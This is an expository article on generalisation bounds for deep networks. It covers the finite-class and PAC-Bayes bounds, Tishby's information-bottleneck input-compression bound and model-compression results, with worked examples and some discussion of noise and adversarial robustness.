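# Information compression as a bound on generalisation in deep networks, and what it says about robustness

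## Generalisation gaps, robustness and the quantities used to bound them

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Statistical learning theory, which studies learning from samples, has supplied such bounds since the 1970s, and they work well for small models. Deep neural networks pass an input through many layers of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and often have far more parameters than training examples. The older bounds are then typically too loose to rule out even the worst possible performance on new data. One family of replacements is based on the idea that a network should generalise if it is compressed in some sense, either because it keeps little information about its inputs, because a short description captures the whole network, or because training takes little information from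 the particular sample. Some of this work also makes claims about robustness, which is how well a model's accuracy holds up when noise or an attacker alters the inputs.

### Errors and gaps

A classifier assigns each input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong, and its test error is the same measure on held-out examples. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. When researchers measure loss (a numerical penalty for bad predictions) instead of error, the gap is test loss minus training loss.

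Papers define "generalisation error" differently. Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018), in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, use it for the absolute value of the difference. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding generalization error with input compression*, use it for the signed difference and warn that other authors use it to mean test error. A small gap does not prove that a classifier is good, because a model that guesses at random on a two-class task scores about 50% on both the training and test sets and so has a gap of about zero.

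Robust error is the share of perturbed held-out examples that a model gets wrong. A robust generalisation gap compares this share with performance on the training set, whose inputs can be either clean or perturbed.

A small invented example shows how much the choice matters. Two classifiers, A and B, each separate two classes with a flat boundary. Each gets 1% of the training examples and 5% of the test examples wrong. Every example lies at distance 1 from A's boundary but only 0.25 from B's. Now add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The noise carries an input across A's boundary 2.3% of the time and across B's boundary 30.9% of the time. (An input on the wrong side becomes correct if it crosses.)

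| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Test error | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Generalisation gap | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Robust error | 7.0% | 32.8% |
| Robust gap, clean training inputs | 6.0 points | 31.8 points |
| Robust gap, noisy training inputs | 3.8 points | 1.5 points |

Test error does not show that B fails on a third of noisy inputs. The last row is misleading because B does so badly on noisy training inputs that it has almost no gap, so it looks like the better model by that measure.

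### The finite-class bound

Most of the bounds discussed below descend from one short derivation. Take a single classifier h, chosen without looking at the data, and N examples drawn independently from the same source as future data. Write L̂(h) for its error on those examples and L(h) for its true error, the probability that it gets a new example wrong. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample flatters h by ε or more:

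P( L(h) − L̂(h) ≥ ε ) ≤ e^(−2Nε²)

A test set of 2,000 examples gives a useful estimate of the true error, which exceeds the measured error by more than 2.7 percentage points at most 5% of the time.

The same reasoning fails on the training set, because the training algorithm picked h precisely for doing well there. The standard repair is to cover every classifier that training could have picked. Let H be a finite set of classifiers, fixed before anyone sees the data, and let |H| be their number. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So the chance that the sample flatters at least one member of H by ε or more is at most |H| e^(−2Nε²). Set this equal to a small number δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in H satisfies

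gap ≤ √( (log|H| + log(1/δ)) / 2N )

where the logarithms are natural ones. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the bound in this one-sided form. A limit on the gap in both directions costs slightly more: *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) has log(2|H|) in place of log|H|. Either way the proof needs independent examples, and it needs the new data to come from the same distribution as the training data. Perturbed test inputs do not.

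With 1,000 training examples, 1,000 candidate classifiers and δ = 0.05, the bound is 7.0 percentage points. A million candidates raise it only to 9.2, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of classifiers. This logarithm also connects the bound to compression, since singling out one member of H takes log₂|H| yes-or-no answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly interprets log|H| as the length of a description of the chosen classifier. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), another textbook, notes that the same general form, the square root of complexity over sample size, recurs with many different measures of complexity. Much of the later argument is about which measure to use.

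### Why counting parameters fails

The obvious way to measure the size of a neural network's hypothesis class H is to count the network's parameters. If a network has 1.65 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, log|H| is about 36.6 million. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the bound on the generalisation gap is then about 19, or 1,900 percentage points, although the gap cannot exceed 100 points. Storing each parameter in a single bit reduces the bound to about 340 points. A bound of ten points would require a class in which each member can be described in about 1,440 bits.

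A bound is vacuous if it guarantees no more than what is true without it. For two-class tasks, Galloway and colleagues set the threshold at 50%, since a classifier can reach 50% accuracy by guessing.

A generalisation bound can be vacuous because of the hypothesis class, even when the proof is not loose. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* gives the example of predicting from a student's ID whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the class H contains all 2^(2n) possible rules, and the learner sees n students. Some rule in H fits all of those n perfectly, but the learner can only guess for the students it has not seen, who make up at least half of the total, so its expected error is at least 25%. The finite-class bound on the error is at least 83% here, which is correct but useless as a guarantee, and its high value reflects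 a real difficulty in learning with this class.

Parameter count is a poor measure of flexibility. Theorists measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way using two labels. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) note in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the sine curves sin(αx) have infinite VC dimension but only one parameter, α.

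### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label with a random one and retrained standard image classifiers with the same settings. Their experiment made it hard to defend the classical account by arguing that training only reaches a small part of what an architecture can express, and that this effective class is small enough for the bound to work.

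Zhang and colleagues showed that deep networks can fit random labels. They trained a small version of the Inception architecture, with 1.65 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 without explicit regularisation (added measures to discourage overfitting). With the true labels, it reached 100% accuracy in training and 85.75% on the test set, a gap of about 14 points. With random labels, it again reached 100% in training but only 9.78% on the test set, which is about chance for ten classes. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Networks could also fit the training data when the images were replaced with random pixels. When only some of the labels were corrupted, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as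 the share of corrupted labels grew.

Any bound that depends only on the architecture, the training procedure and the number of examples takes the same value for both Inception networks. To hold for the network trained on random labels, it must allow a gap of about 90 points, so it cannot explain why the other network has a gap of 14. This argument applies to bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random labels, so it must be close to its maximum here. Uniform stability measures how much the trained model depends on any single example, and is a property of the training algorithm regardless of the labels.

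The experiment does not refute the theorems. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the classical guarantee is worst-case. A class needs limited capacity to generalise under every possible distribution of data, but a rich class can still do well on the distributions that actually occur. Bounds that use properties of the data or of the trained network could therefore still be informative. Compression bounds use such properties, and replacing the true labels with random ones has since become a standard check on these bounds, including the input-compression bound.

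### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a random input X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

in bits. (The letter H is standard for entropy as well as for a class of classifiers; the two are unrelated.) Suppose X is one of four images, a, b, c or d, each with probability 1/4. Its entropy is 2 bits, and two yes-or-no questions identify the image. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy drops to 1.75 bits, because a good guesser asks about the likeliest image first.

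A network turns X into a representation Z, the output of some chosen layer; the part of the network that does this is the encoder. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X:

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

where H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains once Z is known. Let the encoder map a and b to 0, and c and d to 1. Anyone who sees Z still has two equally likely images to choose from, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so I(X;Z) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit. An encoder that gives each image its own value keeps all 2 bits, and one that gives every image the same value keeps none. If the first encoder's output flips at random one time in ten, the information falls from 1 bit to about 0.53.

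If the groups are equal in size and there is no noise, the representation separates the inputs into 2 to the power I(X;Z) groups, which is two in the first case. The input-compression bound puts this power where the finite-class bound has log|H|, so each extra bit doubles the term, and units matter more than usual. Many authors use natural logarithms and report information in nats, with 1 bit equal to about 0.693 nats. A value of 5 nats is about 7.2 bits, which makes the term about 148. Mistaking the nats for bits would give 2⁵ = 32.

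### Gaussian noise and the fast gradient sign method

Two perturbations recur in the evidence on robustness. The simpler is Gaussian noise, which adds to each pixel an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Galloway and colleagues use a variance of 1/16 for EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, and 1/4 for their four other datasets.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an attack, and it comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss J with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which each pixel would have to move to make the classifier do worse. Then every pixel moves by the same small amount ε in its own harmful direction:

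x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

The attack changes each pixel only slightly, but the effects add up. In a linear model with n input pixels and weights of average size m, it shifts the output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even when ε stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on attacked ones, with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The attack in Galloway and colleagues is far weaker, with ε = 4/255 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is two brightness steps in an ordinary 8-bit image.

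FGSM finds the worst perturbation of its size for logistic regression, but not necessarily for deep networks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) cautions that the method is designed more for speed than for optimality. A network's error under FGSM is therefore a lower bound on its error under the best attack of the same size.

A model's errors in random noise are closely related to its vulnerability to adversarial attacks. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from the fact that, for a linear model, the error rate in Gaussian noise around an image determines the distance from that image to the decision boundary. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at distance 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, typical noise of that strength moves the image by 5.54,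 so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy image. For most of the test images they tried on deep networks, the distance to the nearest error they found was close to this linear prediction. Individual images can differ from it, and for one image the formula gave 0.081 while the attack found an error at 0.159.

Training on noise is also a weak defence against FGSM, at least in the experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues. A network trained with random pixel shifts of size ε still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for ordinary training. Results for random noise should therefore not be used to infer robustness to FGSM, or the reverse.

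### Kendall's τ and two readings of the robustness claim

A bound can hold for every model without helping to choose between them. Researchers use Kendall's τ to test whether a bound orders models correctly. For every pair of models, they check whether the one with the larger bound also has the larger gap. τ is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, four models with bounds of 10, 20, 30 and 40 points and gaps of 2, 5, 4 and 9 points make six pairs, of which five agree and one disagrees, so τ = 4/6, or about 0.67. A value of 1 means the two orderings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) made τ a common way to evaluate complexity measures.

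Kendall's τ ignores magnitudes, so a high value does not show that a bound holds. Galloway and colleagues point out that a low value does not show that a bound fails either, since gaps of 1% and 29% are both compatible with a bound of 30%. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes that τ does not distinguish between hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. A high τ across models with varied settings may hide a failure among models that differ in only one.

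The claim that a bound tracks robustness "better than test error" can mean that the bound predicts robust error better than test error does, or that the bound predicts robust error better than it predicts test error. Suppose that over some set of models the bound has a τ of 0.4 with robust error and 0.3 with test error, while test error has a τ of 0.7 with robust error. Only the second reading is then true, and anyone with a test set could predict robust error better from test error than from the bound.

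## The case for compressing the input

Naftali Tishby and his collaborators argued that a deep network generalises because its layers discard information irrelevant to the label. A photograph of a cat contains many details of lighting, background and fur, but few of them help to distinguish a cat from a dog. A network that keeps every detail can tell all the training images apart, so it can fit any labels, even random ones. If it keeps only a few distinctions, it has to treat many images alike. Getting the training labels right is then unlikely to be luck, because the network could fit only a small fraction of the possible labellings.

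### The information bottleneck objective

The idea predates the success of deep learning. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) asked how to compress a signal while keeping the part that matters. They used speech as one example. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, so someone who only wants the words can compress a recording much further than someone who wants to play it back. Rate-distortion theory, the standard theory of lossy compression, requires the user to specify in advance how serious each kind of error is, and nobody knows the right rule for speech. Tishby and colleagues instead let a second variable, Y, define what is relevant. Y is the transcript in speech recognition, the speaker's identity in speaker identification, and the label in classification.

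They look for the encoder, which may be partly random, that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

Here I(Z;Y) is the information the representation keeps about the label, and β sets how much weight that information gets. At β = 0, the best encoder maps every input to the same value. As β grows, the best encoder keeps more of the details that help predict the label.

Take the four equally likely images a, b, c and d again, and suppose that a and b show cats while c and d show dogs. Four possible encoders score as follows (lower is better):

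| Groups | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Objective at β = 3 | Objective at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |
| a, b / c, d | 1 bit | 1 bit | −2 | 0.5 |
| a, c / b, d | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 | 1 |
| Each on its own | 2 bits | 1 bit | −1 | 1.5 |

At β = 3 the best encoder groups the images by animal. At β = 0.5 it keeps nothing, because the objective gives a bit about the label less weight than a bit kept about the image.

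The two encoders in the middle rows keep the same amount of information about the input, but only one is useful for telling cats from dogs, so compression alone does not make a good classifier. In the theory, a small I(X;Z) keeps the generalisation gap small and a large I(Z;Y) makes accurate prediction possible. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2021), a doctoral thesis that Tishby supervised, expresses the lost label information, I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y), exactly as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the label probabilities given X and those given only Z.

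### From the objective to a bound

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied this objective to deep networks. Each layer of an ordinary network receives only the output of the layer before it. The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, says that processing a signal cannot add information about where the signal came from. If Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the outputs of successive layers, and Ŷ is the predicted label, then

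H(X) ≥ I(X;Z₁) ≥ I(X;Z₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X;Ŷ)

I(X;Y) ≥ I(Z₁;Y) ≥ I(Z₂;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(Ŷ;Y)

Later layers cannot recover information about the label Y that an earlier layer has lost. An ideal layer therefore loses information about the input X without losing any about Y. Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed this as the goal of deep learning.

Tishby and Zaslavsky also gave a statistical reason for compressing the input. The 1999 method assumes that the joint distribution of X and Y is known, but a learner has only a sample. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby had shown in 2010 that the label information measured on n examples differs from its true value by at most an amount of order K|Y|/√n, where K is the number of values that Z can take and |Y| is the number of classes. This bound does not depend on the number of possible inputs. Tishby and Zaslavsky replaced K with 2 to the power I(X;Z), as an effective number of values.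 The raw input contains all the available information about the label, but it has so many possible values that the bound is too loose to be useful for a sample of realistic size. They concluded that "compression is thus necessary for generalization". Their argument shows only that compression is sufficient for a guarantee, because an upper bound that grows with K does not rule out good generalisation without compression.

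In 2017 Tishby presented a limit on the generalisation gap. Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017) reported that a video of a talk he gave in Berlin had spread widely among AI researchers, and Weng's (2017) notes on one of his talks already contain the formula. In the abstract of his November lecture *Information Theory of Deep Learning*, Tishby (2017) called it the input-compression bound and described the dimension of the hypothesis class as ill-defined for deep learning. Shwartz-Ziv, Amichai Painsky and Tishby wrote out a proof in a 2019 manuscript, which Shwartz-Ziv reproduces in his thesis and marks as unpublished. Galloway and colleagues believed that their 2022 study was the first to test the bound empirically.

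The error term in the 2015 bound is proportional to 2 to the power I(X;Z), so each extra bit of I(X;Z) requires four times as many examples to keep the term the same size. The 2017 bound requires only twice as many.

### Deriving the bound

The derivation starts from the finite-class bound, applied to a task with two labels. If there are M possible inputs and a classifier can label each of them freely, there are 2^M possible classifiers. The logarithm of this number is M ln 2, which for images is far larger than the number of examples in any training set. The proof replaces M with a much smaller number.

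Most possible inputs never occur. When an input X has many components and each depends directly on only a few others, nearly all the probability falls on a typical set of about 2^H(X) inputs, each with a probability of roughly 2^(−H(X)). Consider images of 1,000 pixels in which each pixel is independently black with probability 0.1. There are 2^1000 such images, but the entropy is only 469 bits, so about 2^469 of them account for nearly all the probability. A half-black image is possible but will practically never occur.

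The encoder then sorts these typical inputs into cells, with about 2^H(X|Z) of them sharing each value of Z. Dividing the size of the typical set by the size of a cell gives the number of clusters that the representation can distinguish:

2^H(X) / 2^H(X|Z) = 2^(H(X) − H(X|Z)) = 2^I(X;Z)

If the encoder keeps 8 bits of information about each 1,000-pixel image, it sorts the images into 2^8 = 256 clusters of about 2^461 images each. Tishby and colleagues had already counted clusters this way in 1999.

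A classifier that sees only Z must give the same label to every input in a cluster. With two classes, it has 2 options for each cluster, and so 2^(2^I(X;Z)) possible labellings in all. For the 1,000-pixel images this is 2^256 labellings, compared with 2 to the power 2^469 for a classifier that can treat every typical image separately. Writing I for I(X;Z), the natural logarithm of the number of labellings is 2^I × ln 2. With this in place of log|H|, the finite-class bound becomes

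gap ≤ √( (2^I ln 2 + log(1/δ)) / 2N )

The published formula leaves out the factor ln 2:

gap ≤ √( (2^I + log(1/δ)) / 2N )

For two classes, the omitted factor is ln 2, about 0.69, so leaving it out only loosens the bound, by a factor of at most 1.2. With k classes the factor would be ln k, which is greater than 1 for three or more classes, so the published formula would be too small. Shwartz-Ziv states the two-sided version, with log(2/δ) in place of log(1/δ).

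### A worked example

For one network trained on 1,000 EuroSAT images, Galloway and colleagues estimated that the representation kept at most 5.37 nats of information about the input. Dividing by 0.693 converts this to 7.75 bits, and 2^7.75 is about 215 clusters. At 95% confidence δ is 0.05 and log(1/δ) is about 3.0, so

gap ≤ √( (215 + 3) / 2000 ) ≈ 0.33

or 33 percentage points. If the factor ln 2 is kept, the bound is 27.6 points.

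The bound is sensitive to the amount of information, as the following values of the published formula show:

| Information kept | Clusters | Bound with 1,000 examples | Bound with 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| 6.75 bits | 107 | 23.5% | 16.6% |
| 7.75 bits | 215 | 33.0% | 23.3% |
| 8.75 bits | 430 | 46.5% | 32.9% |
| 9.75 bits | 859 | 65.7% | 46.4% |

Compressing the input by one more bit halves the number of clusters and lowers the bound from 33.0% to 23.5%. Doubling the training set has almost the same effect, lowering it to 23.3%. *The Information Theory of Deep Learning* (Tishby, Zaslavsky and Schwartz-Ziv, 2018), a set of tutorial slides, gives the general rule that compressing the input by K bits is like having 2^K times as many training examples. The rule stops working when there are only a few clusters, because the confidence term, log(1/δ), does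 not shrink as the number of clusters falls.

With 1,000 examples, the bound passes 50% and becomes vacuous for a two-class task once the network keeps about 9 bits of information about the input. This is a severe limit, since an uncompressed 64-by-64 colour image takes about 98,000 bits to store. The claim is that networks that generalise well discard nearly all of this information.

Unlike the classical bounds, the input-compression bound can take different values for a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels. Suppose an encoder, chosen in advance, has far fewer than 1,000 clusters for 1,000 training images. Many images then share a cluster, and if their labels are random, two images in the same cluster have different labels half the time. A classifier given only the clusters therefore cannot fit all the labels. Fitting random labels takes roughly 1,000 clusters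 or more, which makes the bound at least 71%. True labels can be fitted with far fewer clusters if similar images tend to have the same label.

### Why the last hidden layer, and why network size drops out

Any layer can serve as Z in the derivation, because the network's prediction depends on the input only through that layer's output. By the data processing inequality, I(X;Z) never increases from one layer to the next, so the last hidden layer gives the tightest bound of any hidden layer. Shwartz-Ziv expects the final hidden layers to keep only a few bits in typical cases, which would make the bound much tighter than one based on the size of the network. In their 2018 slides, Tishby and colleagues claim that, for large typical inputs, two numbers characterise the whole network: the information the last hidden layer keeps about the input, which determines how many examples the network needs,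 and the information it keeps about the label, which determines how accurate the network can be.

Classical bounds get worse as networks grow, although, as Weng points out, larger networks are expected to perform better. The input-compression bound avoids this because the count of labellings does not depend on the number of parameters before or after Z. The layers after Z turn clusters into labels. Adding parameters to them cannot increase the count, which already includes every possible labelling of the clusters. The derivation treats the layers before Z, the encoder, as one fixed function, however many parameters they have. A small network and a very large one therefore have the same bound if they keep the same amount of information.

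The bound also does not depend directly on the individual weights, because mutual information does not change when an invertible function transforms the representation, for example by reordering the units in a layer. Networks with different weights and architectures can therefore have the same I(X;Z). Size can still matter indirectly if larger networks keep more or less information about their inputs.

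### What the argument assumes

The count of 2^I clusters depends on typicality. The theorem in the thesis assumes that X is a high-dimensional ergodic Markov random field. In such a field, each component depends directly on a limited set of neighbours, and averages over one large pattern match averages over many patterns. Tishby and colleagues include images, speech, text and long molecular sequences among the data that qualify. The theorem holds when the number of dimensions is "large enough", but it gives no threshold. Typicality also gives only approximate set sizes, and the error in the exponent can grow with the number of dimensions. This matters because I(X;Z) may be only a few bits, while the two entropies whose difference defines it may be hundreds or thousands of bits.

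The count is right only if the clusters are also about equally likely. Suppose one cluster contains half the probability and 1,000 small clusters share the other half equally. The information is then 5.98 bits, which corresponds to 63 clusters and a bound of 18% with 1,000 examples. There are actually 1,001 clusters, which gives a bound of 71%. The count is too low because rare clusters add little information, even though each one doubles the number of possible labellings.

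The theorem also assumes that the labels are somewhat noisy, so that no input determines its label with certainty. Tishby and colleagues accept that the information bottleneck is trivial for completely deterministic rules.

The most important assumption is that the encoder is fixed in advance. The finite-class bound requires a set of classifiers chosen before anyone sees the data, and here the clusters define that set. An encoder trained on separate data and then frozen meets this condition. In ordinary deep learning, however, the encoder is trained on the same examples used in the bound. Shwartz-Ziv acknowledges that this can lead to considerable overfitting. He also notes that when a representation contains little information about the label, exponentially many encoders share the same value of I(X;Z), so the count of classifiers may be too low by a large factor.

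His answer to both concerns relies on stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples. He argues that its random fluctuations erase irrelevant detail late in training. Other researchers dispute this compression phase, and *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, Van Den Berg and colleagues, 2019) reports evidence that compression and generalisation may not be causally related. He also argues that training practically never reaches most of the possible encoders, and that few remain once a representation is close to the best possible trade-off between compression and label information. The proof uses none of these arguments about training. It covers only encoders chosen independently of the training sample, and the inequality can fail for learned encoders.

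## The case for compressing the model

Compressing the whole trained network, encoder included, gives a bound that still holds when the encoder is trained on the same examples. There are few short messages, so they can describe only a few networks, and it is unlikely that any of those would fit a large training set without having found a real pattern. On this view, a form of Occam's razor, a network generalises because the trained model has a short description.

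Describing a network in few bits is different from discarding information about its inputs. A layer that copies its input unchanged takes few bits to describe but keeps all the information in that input. An encoder that assigns each of a million images to one of two groups by coin toss keeps only one bit about each image, but describing the encoder requires listing all million tosses.

### From code length to a bound

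The derivation starts with a code, which gives each network its own string of bits. The analyst must fix the code before seeing the data, and no string may be the beginning of another, so that a reader knows where each one ends. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code. If K is the length of a string in bits, the sum of 2^(−K) over all the strings in a code of this kind is at most 1. (Here it is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.)

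The finite-class bound divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among the classifiers. The description-length bound divides it by length instead, and gives a network with a K-bit description the share δ × 2^(−K). For n training examples, setting Hoeffding's limit, e^(−2nε²), equal to this share and solving for ε gives

gap ≤ √( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The shares add up to at most δ, so by the union bound the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every network in the code at once. Training can therefore use any method to search these networks with the same n examples, and the bound still holds for whichever one it finds.

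MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. At 95% confidence, the bound is 21.5 percentage points for a network described in 8,000 bits and 68.0 points for one described in 80,000 bits. A limit of 8,000 bits is tight, since it allows only 250 parameters at the usual 32 bits each. Still, an extra bit raises this bound much less than it raises the input-compression bound, where it doubles the main term.

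The description-length bound also passes the random-label check. There are fewer than 2^(K+1) descriptions of at most K bits, and each describes a network that matches n random two-class labels with probability 2^(−n). The chance that any of them fits all the labels is therefore below 2^(K+1−n), which is tiny unless K is close to n. So a network that fits random labels almost certainly needs a description of about n bits or more. At K = n the bound is about 59 percentage points, which is vacuous for two classes.

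### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound extends this reasoning to a randomised classifier, which draws its weights afresh from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. The analyst fixes another distribution over networks, the prior P, before seeing the data. The bound then charges for the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P. In the version that Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) quote in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

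average gap under Q ≤ √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) )

Any code defines a prior that gives a network with a K-bit description a probability proportional to 2^(−K). If Q puts all its weight on that network, its divergence from the prior is at most K ln 2 nats, and the result is the description-length bound with slightly different constants.

Spreading Q over many networks lowers the charge. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to 1,024 networks, so that naming one takes 10 bits. If 256 of them fit the data equally well, Q can cover all 256, and the divergence is log₂(1024/256) = 2 bits. The other 8 bits would only say which of the 256 to use, and that makes no difference to the fit. PAC-Bayes bounds therefore favour solutions in a region of weight space where small changes to the weights do little harm. (Researchers have also derived PAC-Bayes bounds on robust error, but the bounds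 below all concern unperturbed inputs.)

### Randomised networks on MNIST

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, reported what they believed to be the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with more parameters than training examples. They turned MNIST into a two-class task, digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images. They trained six fully connected networks, with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters, in the ordinary way. Then they replaced each weight with a normal distribution around its trained value, and used gradient descent to adjust the centres and widths of these distributions to minimise the bound. They centred the prior on the network's random initial weights.

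The bounds on test error were between 16.1% and 22.3%. The randomised networks' measured test errors were between 3.2% and 3.5%, and the original networks' were between 1.3% and 1.8%. In the best case, the divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits, and the randomised network got 2.8% of the training images wrong. The square-root formula above would give a bound of about 24.5% for these values. Dziugaite and Roy reached 16.1% by using a version of the inequality that is tighter when the training error is close to zero. For a network trained on random labels, the divergence was 201,131 nats and the bound was vacuous.

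This bound is much looser than one from a test set. Dziugaite and Roy got an upper limit of around 3% on the error using held-out images. They wanted to show that a bound computed from the training data alone could be informative for such large networks.

### Why ordinary training might give compressible networks

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, objected that optimising a bound gives little insight into what makes a network generalise. They looked for a property that would make ordinarily trained networks compressible, and proposed noise stability. They added noise 10% as large as the signal to the input of one layer of VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The disturbance shrank rapidly as it passed through the later layers. Compressing a layer also introduces errors, so a network that damps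 noise should tolerate rough compression.

Their algorithm generates k random matrices of +1s and −1s before looking at the data. For each weight matrix, it stores only k numbers, the inner products with these random matrices, and rebuilds an approximate weight matrix from them. The random matrices add nothing to the description because they do not depend on the sample. Suppose the compressed network g has q stored numbers, each with r possible values, and its outputs stay within γ of the original network's outputs on all m training examples. Then, with high probability,

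true error of g ≤ training margin error of the original + O( √( q log r / m ) )

The margin error is the share of training examples on which the score for the right class does not exceed the score for every other class by more than γ.

On VGG-19, the algorithm's results varied widely by layer. It reduced the twelfth layer's 2.36 million weights to about 23,000 effective parameters but increased the sixth layer's count from 590,000 to 3.5 million. These counts leave out constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on depth. Even so, the counts that Arora and colleagues list for seven layers add up to about 4.2 million, against 50,000 training images, so the theorem gives no usable bound on the error rate. The result is still a very large improvement on the best earlier bound based on the sizes of the weights, which came to about 10¹⁵ on the same network.

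### From compressed files to error rates

Engineers had already been compressing networks to fit them onto phones. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, put the sizes of such compressed networks into a PAC-Bayes bound. For MNIST, they took LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 431,000 parameters, and pruned it by setting all but 1.5% of its weights to zero. They then quantised the remaining weights, rounding each to one of 16 values, and stored the result in 8.1 KiB (1 KiB is 8,192 bits). The network also tolerated random noise on its weights, which saved another 1.9 KiB in the same way as the spread-out Q above. The final size of 6.2 KiB gave a bound of 46% on test error, compared with 90% error for random guessing among the ten classes.

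ImageNet was harder. A compressed version of MobileNet, a network designed for phones, had an effective size of 350 KiB and an error bound of 96.5%. Guessing among 1,000 classes gives an error of 99.9%, so the bound is non-vacuous, but it guarantees only that the network gets at least 3.5% of new images right, compared with the 65% of training images it got right. Zhou and colleagues estimated that a sharp bound would need an effective size of about 30 KiB.

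They also proved a partial converse. If a classifier gets its training examples right much more often than new ones, its answers help reveal which examples were in the training set. It must therefore carry information about the sample, which puts a lower limit on its average description length. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, pruning half the weights did almost no damage, even to networks trained on random labels. With heavier pruning, training accuracy fell faster in networks trained with a larger share of random labels.

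### Training inside a small random subspace

Lotfi and colleagues got much smaller descriptions in 2022 by building compression into training. They start with random initial weights θ₀ and a fixed random matrix P, and train only a short vector w:

θ = θ₀ + Pw

Here θ is the full set of weights. A random seed chosen in advance determines θ₀ and P, so only w needs describing. For MNIST, w has 1,000 entries. Training then rounds each entry to one of seven learned levels, and arithmetic coding (a compression method that uses fewer bits for common values) stores the result. If the seven levels are equally common, each entry takes log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits, for a total of about 2,800. The table of levels adds about 180 bits. The description must also include any settings the researchers tuned on the training data, so a choice among eight combinations adds three bits.

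The supplement to *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* compares this method with pruning the same kinds of network:

| Dataset | Compressed size | Bound on test error | Bound with pruning instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 47.9% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 54.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.3 KB | 36.1% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 100% |
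| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 99.9% |

On ImageNet the bound was 93.5%, a small improvement on Zhou and colleagues.

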